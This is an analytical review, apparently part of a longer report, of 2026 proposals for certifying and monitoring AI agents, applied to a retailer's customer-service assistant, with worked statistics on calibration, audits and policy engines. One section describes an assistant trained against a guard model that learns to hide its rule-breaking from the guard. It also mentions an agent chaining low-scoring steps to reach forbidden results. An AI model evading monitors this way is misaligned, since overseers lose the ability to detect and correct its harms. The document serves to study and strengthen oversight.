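Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies the same reasoning to agreement among repeated answers. The operator asks a model each of $n$ test questions ten times, groups matching answers and ranks the groups by size. The score for a question is the rank of the right answer, or infinity if it never appears. The operator then sorts the scores and finds the $k$-th smallest, $M$, where

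$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate. For a new question, the $M$ most common answers will include the right one with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose $n$ is 99 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so $k$ is 90. If the right answer ranks first on 85 questions, second on 8 and never appears on 6, the 90th score is 2. The operator would have to keep two answers per question to meet the 90% target, which is little help to a customer who needs a single answer.

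Mouzouni therefore also reports a "reliability level", the number of questions on which the most common answer is right, divided by $n+1$. This is almost the same as the accuracy of the majority answer, and in this example it is 85%. It can help an operator decide whether to deploy a model for a kind of question, but not which replies to review.

Mouzouni tested the method on real models, though only on single questions, not on agents carrying out tasks in several steps. These are the main results for GPT-4.1, with a target of 90% for the answer sets:

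| Benchmark | Calibration questions | Reliability level | Majority answer right on new questions | Answer set includes the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| BigBench, film recommendations | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
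| HumanEval, programming | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% |

The reliability level is supposed to be a lower bound on the majority answer's accuracy, but it was too high on MMLU and HumanEval. Mouzouni says the level should differ from test results by at most $1/(n+1)$, or 0.2 percentage points with 500 questions, but on MMLU the gap was 3.6 points. Chance can explain such differences, because the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and any one set may give a level that is too high. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 quick checks are enough, but with 50, a model whose majority answer is right 85% of the time could easily get a reliability level between about 75% and 95%.

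The answer sets missed the 90% target on three benchmarks. Mouzouni attributes this to questions that the model never answered correctly, and reports that the sets included the right answer over 93% of the time on "solvable" questions. But a question counts as solvable only if the right answer appeared in at least one of 20 samples, so a high figure is almost guaranteed. HumanEval has only two groups, "pass" and "fail", so a set containing both gives the operator no information. The MMLU result is also uncertain, because the paper reports 83.8% in its main results and about 98% elsewhere for the same model and target.

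Mouzouni reports that an early-stopping rule cut the number of samples per question from 20 to about 10. The main results already used 10 samples per question, so the rule saves no samples compared with them. The rule as printed also couldn't stop before the twentieth sample, even if every answer matched, so the experiments presumably used a different version.

### When future cases differ from past ones

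The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Mouzouni lists several ways to break this assumption, including picking unusually hard test questions and updating the model after calibration.

A change in what customers ask can break it too. Suppose the assistant's majority answer is right on 95% of ordinary questions and 60% of warranty questions. If 5% of questions are about warranties, overall accuracy is 93%. If a product recall raises that share to 40%, accuracy falls to 81%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

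Weighting can correct for this. The operator gives each labelled warranty question a weight of 8, because such questions are now eight times as common, and each ordinary question a weight of 0.63. The weighted accuracy is 81%. This works only if accuracy within each topic stays the same. If the retailer also changes its warranty, the operator needs new labels.

The guarantee holds on average across questions, so performance on one topic can be much worse even when exchangeability holds. A customer who asks about a warranty gets a wrong answer 40% of the time, whatever the overall error rate is. The retailer could calibrate each topic separately, but it would need enough labels for each one.

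### Proposals for controlling agents as they run

An agent's steps need to be checked before it takes them, and some breaches depend on earlier steps, as when two permitted discounts together exceed a cap. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each step with policy functions. A policy function takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes and a record shared across the organisation's agents, and returns the probability that the step would break a policy. One example in the paper returns 1 if an agent is about to open personal data without having run a required check.

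A policy engine combines the scores, $\pi_j$, into the chance that the step breaks at least one policy:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Depending on $v$, the engine lets the step proceed, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks it.

The formula is correct only if the scores are probabilities and the breaches are independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, but if all twenty respond to the same feature of the step, the true probability of a breach could be as low as 0.05. Some of the proposed scores aren't probabilities, including one that rises linearly with the number of steps the agent has taken.

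Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with, has built a version that treats the scores as indicators of severity, so an operator couldn't use them in the cost rule. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging a new policy's scores before letting the policy block anything. An operator could have reviewers label some of the logged steps and use the labels to calibrate the scores.

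Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives less weight to reported confidence and more to checked results. The scheme mixes an AI recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

$$\text{action} = w \times \text{AI recommendation} + (1-w) \times \text{reference recommendation}$$

The weight, $w$, depends on the AI system's track record and on how uncertain and costly the situation seems. Weighting suits investment decisions, where an organisation can buy an amount between two recommendations. A retailer can't send part of a reply, but it could use a low weight as a reason to review one.

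Dixon proves that changing only the reported confidence leaves the best weight unchanged. Dixon assumes that confidence doesn't affect the value of any decision, so the result follows almost directly from the setup. The result is a property of this scheme and isn't evidence that reported confidence is uninformative.

A more serious weakness is that the scheme's risk measure is zero when the organisation is certain that conditions are bad, however large the expected loss. This happens because the measure multiplies expected loss by uncertainty and by a factor for how fast beliefs are changing. Dixon's objective includes a separate penalty for operational risk, which would have to cover such cases.

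In Dixon's tests, the full scheme did best when the AI system was fragile, improving or reliable, and a simpler rule did best when it was persistently poor. The comparison scored every rule on an objective much like the one the full scheme is designed to maximise, which gives that scheme an advantage.

Banerjee and Raju treat risk as a hidden state that software infers from an AI system's behaviour. Their model predicts the system's next interaction, measures how far the actual one differs, and adjusts its estimates of the risk from data, hardware and models, so it doesn't need a label at every step. But surprising behaviour isn't the same as harmful behaviour. If an assistant had always quoted the wrong return window, the model would predict the wrong answer and need outside evidence to detect the error. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify which component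 is responsible.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose allowing an action only if

$$S \ge U + SB + RG + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the agent's estimated ability to act correctly. The terms on the right cover changes in its behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, risky sequences of actions and a safety margin. For example, one transfer of \$4,800 may be normal, while five in a row to the same account may be fraud.

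Each stage of the system can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it, so false alarms accumulate. Five independent stages that each wrongly block 2% of actions would together block 9.6%. The paper states a preference for false alarms over missed dangers, but it sets a penalty of 2 for false positives and 1 for false negatives. If those terms have their usual meanings, these penalties favor missed dangers, because blocking an action would be worthwhile only if its chance of being harmful exceeded two-thirds.

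*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes running four classifiers in parallel, for sensitive data, false claims, unusual behaviour and actions outside an agent's remit. A gateway would then permit, modify or deny the interaction, or send it to a person. The paper aims for a decision within a tenth of a second, which would leave little time for volatility checks that need ten full replies, or for a slow reasoning guard such as GuardReasoner.

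| Scheme | Basis for decisions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mouzouni | Agreement among answers, calibrated on labelled questions | Tests of real models on single questions |
| Dixon | Track record, uncertainty and cost | Simulations and replayed market history |
| Banerjee and Raju | Hidden risk inferred from behaviour | Proofs under stated assumptions and an illustrative example |
| Marín and Chaudhary | Estimated ability against estimated hidden risk | Working code, with measurements left to future work |
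| Kaptein and colleagues | Policy scores for an agent's whole path | A company's implementation, without experiments |
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Four parallel classifiers | A design compared with three past incidents |

None of this evidence shows how well a scheme would find bad replies or refunds in a live customer-service system.

### When a signal becomes a training target

A signal can become less useful once a developer trains a model to improve its score on that signal. Suppose the retailer penalises the assistant in training whenever a guard model flags a reply. The assistant can lower the penalty by breaking fewer rules, or by breaking them in ways the guard doesn't detect.

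| Per 100,000 replies | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| After training, missed breaches unchanged | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| After training, some breaches take new forms | 45 | 200 | 18% |

Correct flags fall by 90% after training in both cases. In the first, the assistant has improved greatly, but the guard now catches fewer than half of the remaining breaches because training has removed the ones the guard could recognise. In the second, the assistant has also learned to avoid detection. An operator who sees only the flags can't tell the two cases apart.

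Other signals have the same problem. Rewarding an assistant for giving consistent answers lowers semantic entropy, even if the answers are consistently wrong. An employee who keeps editing the assistant's instructions until fewer replies are flagged applies the same pressure without training the model. Customers can also learn where the boundary is. Marín and Chaudhary describe attackers who study an agent's responses and write requests that stay just inside its limits. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

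Training on checked outcomes is safer. For example, a reward with a Brier penalty reduces the incentive to game the signal, provided deliberate errors don't increase the reward. The retailer could also keep at least one signal out of training and use it only for monitoring. If the trained signal improves but the held-out one doesn't, reviewers should look for breaches that the trained signal misses.

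### Random audits

Reviewers who read only flagged replies can measure how many flags are correct, but not how many bad replies the signal misses. In the opening example, they would find 450 harmful replies among the 5,425 flagged. If the other 94,575 contained 50 harmful replies, the signal would have caught 90% of the total, and if they contained 500, it would have caught 47%, but reviewers would see the same queue in both cases.

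To estimate how many harmful replies go unflagged, the operator has to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged replies. If two of 1,000 sampled replies are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.2%, or about 189 of the 94,575 unflagged replies.

Measuring rare failures requires large audits. If 50 of the unflagged replies are harmful, an audit of 1,000 unflagged replies has a 59% chance of finding none. The operator could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that less than about 0.3% of unflagged replies are harmful. That allows for up to 284 missed harmful replies, so the signal might catch as few as 61% of all harmful replies.

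Common errors are much easier to measure. Suppose the retailer reserves 20 of its 200 daily reviews for random audits. After 30 days it has 600 labels. If 9% of those replies are wrong, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points.

An operator can audit more heavily where misses seem likely, such as just below the threshold or on refunds. Each bad reply then has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

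$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bad replies found}} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that the operator selected reply $i$. A bad reply from a group audited at one in ten counts as 10, and one from a group audited at one in 200 counts as 200. Every unflagged reply needs some chance of selection, because otherwise confident, consistent errors could remain invisible.

Automated judges can make a small human audit more informative. Banerjee and Raju describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines machine-made labels with a small number of true ones to detect when risk has risen. The basic correction subtracts the judge's error in the audit from its overall rate. Suppose a judge model marks 2% of all unflagged replies as bad. In a random audit of 1,000 of them, it marks 21 and people mark 6, so it overstates the rate by 1.5 percentage points and the corrected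 estimate is 0.5%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Kaptein and colleagues note that a person given a lot of context under time pressure may approve whatever they see. The operator can mix audited replies with flagged ones without labeling them, so that reviewers don't assume the unflagged ones are fine. It can also add replies with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, the operator should divide its estimate of misses by 0.8.

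The operator can also use the audit labels for recalibration. Flagged replies are a biased sample, so a temperature or conformal threshold fitted to them alone may be wrong for the rest. Adding the audited replies, and weighting each reply by the inverse of its chance of selection, produces a sample that represents everything the assistant sends.
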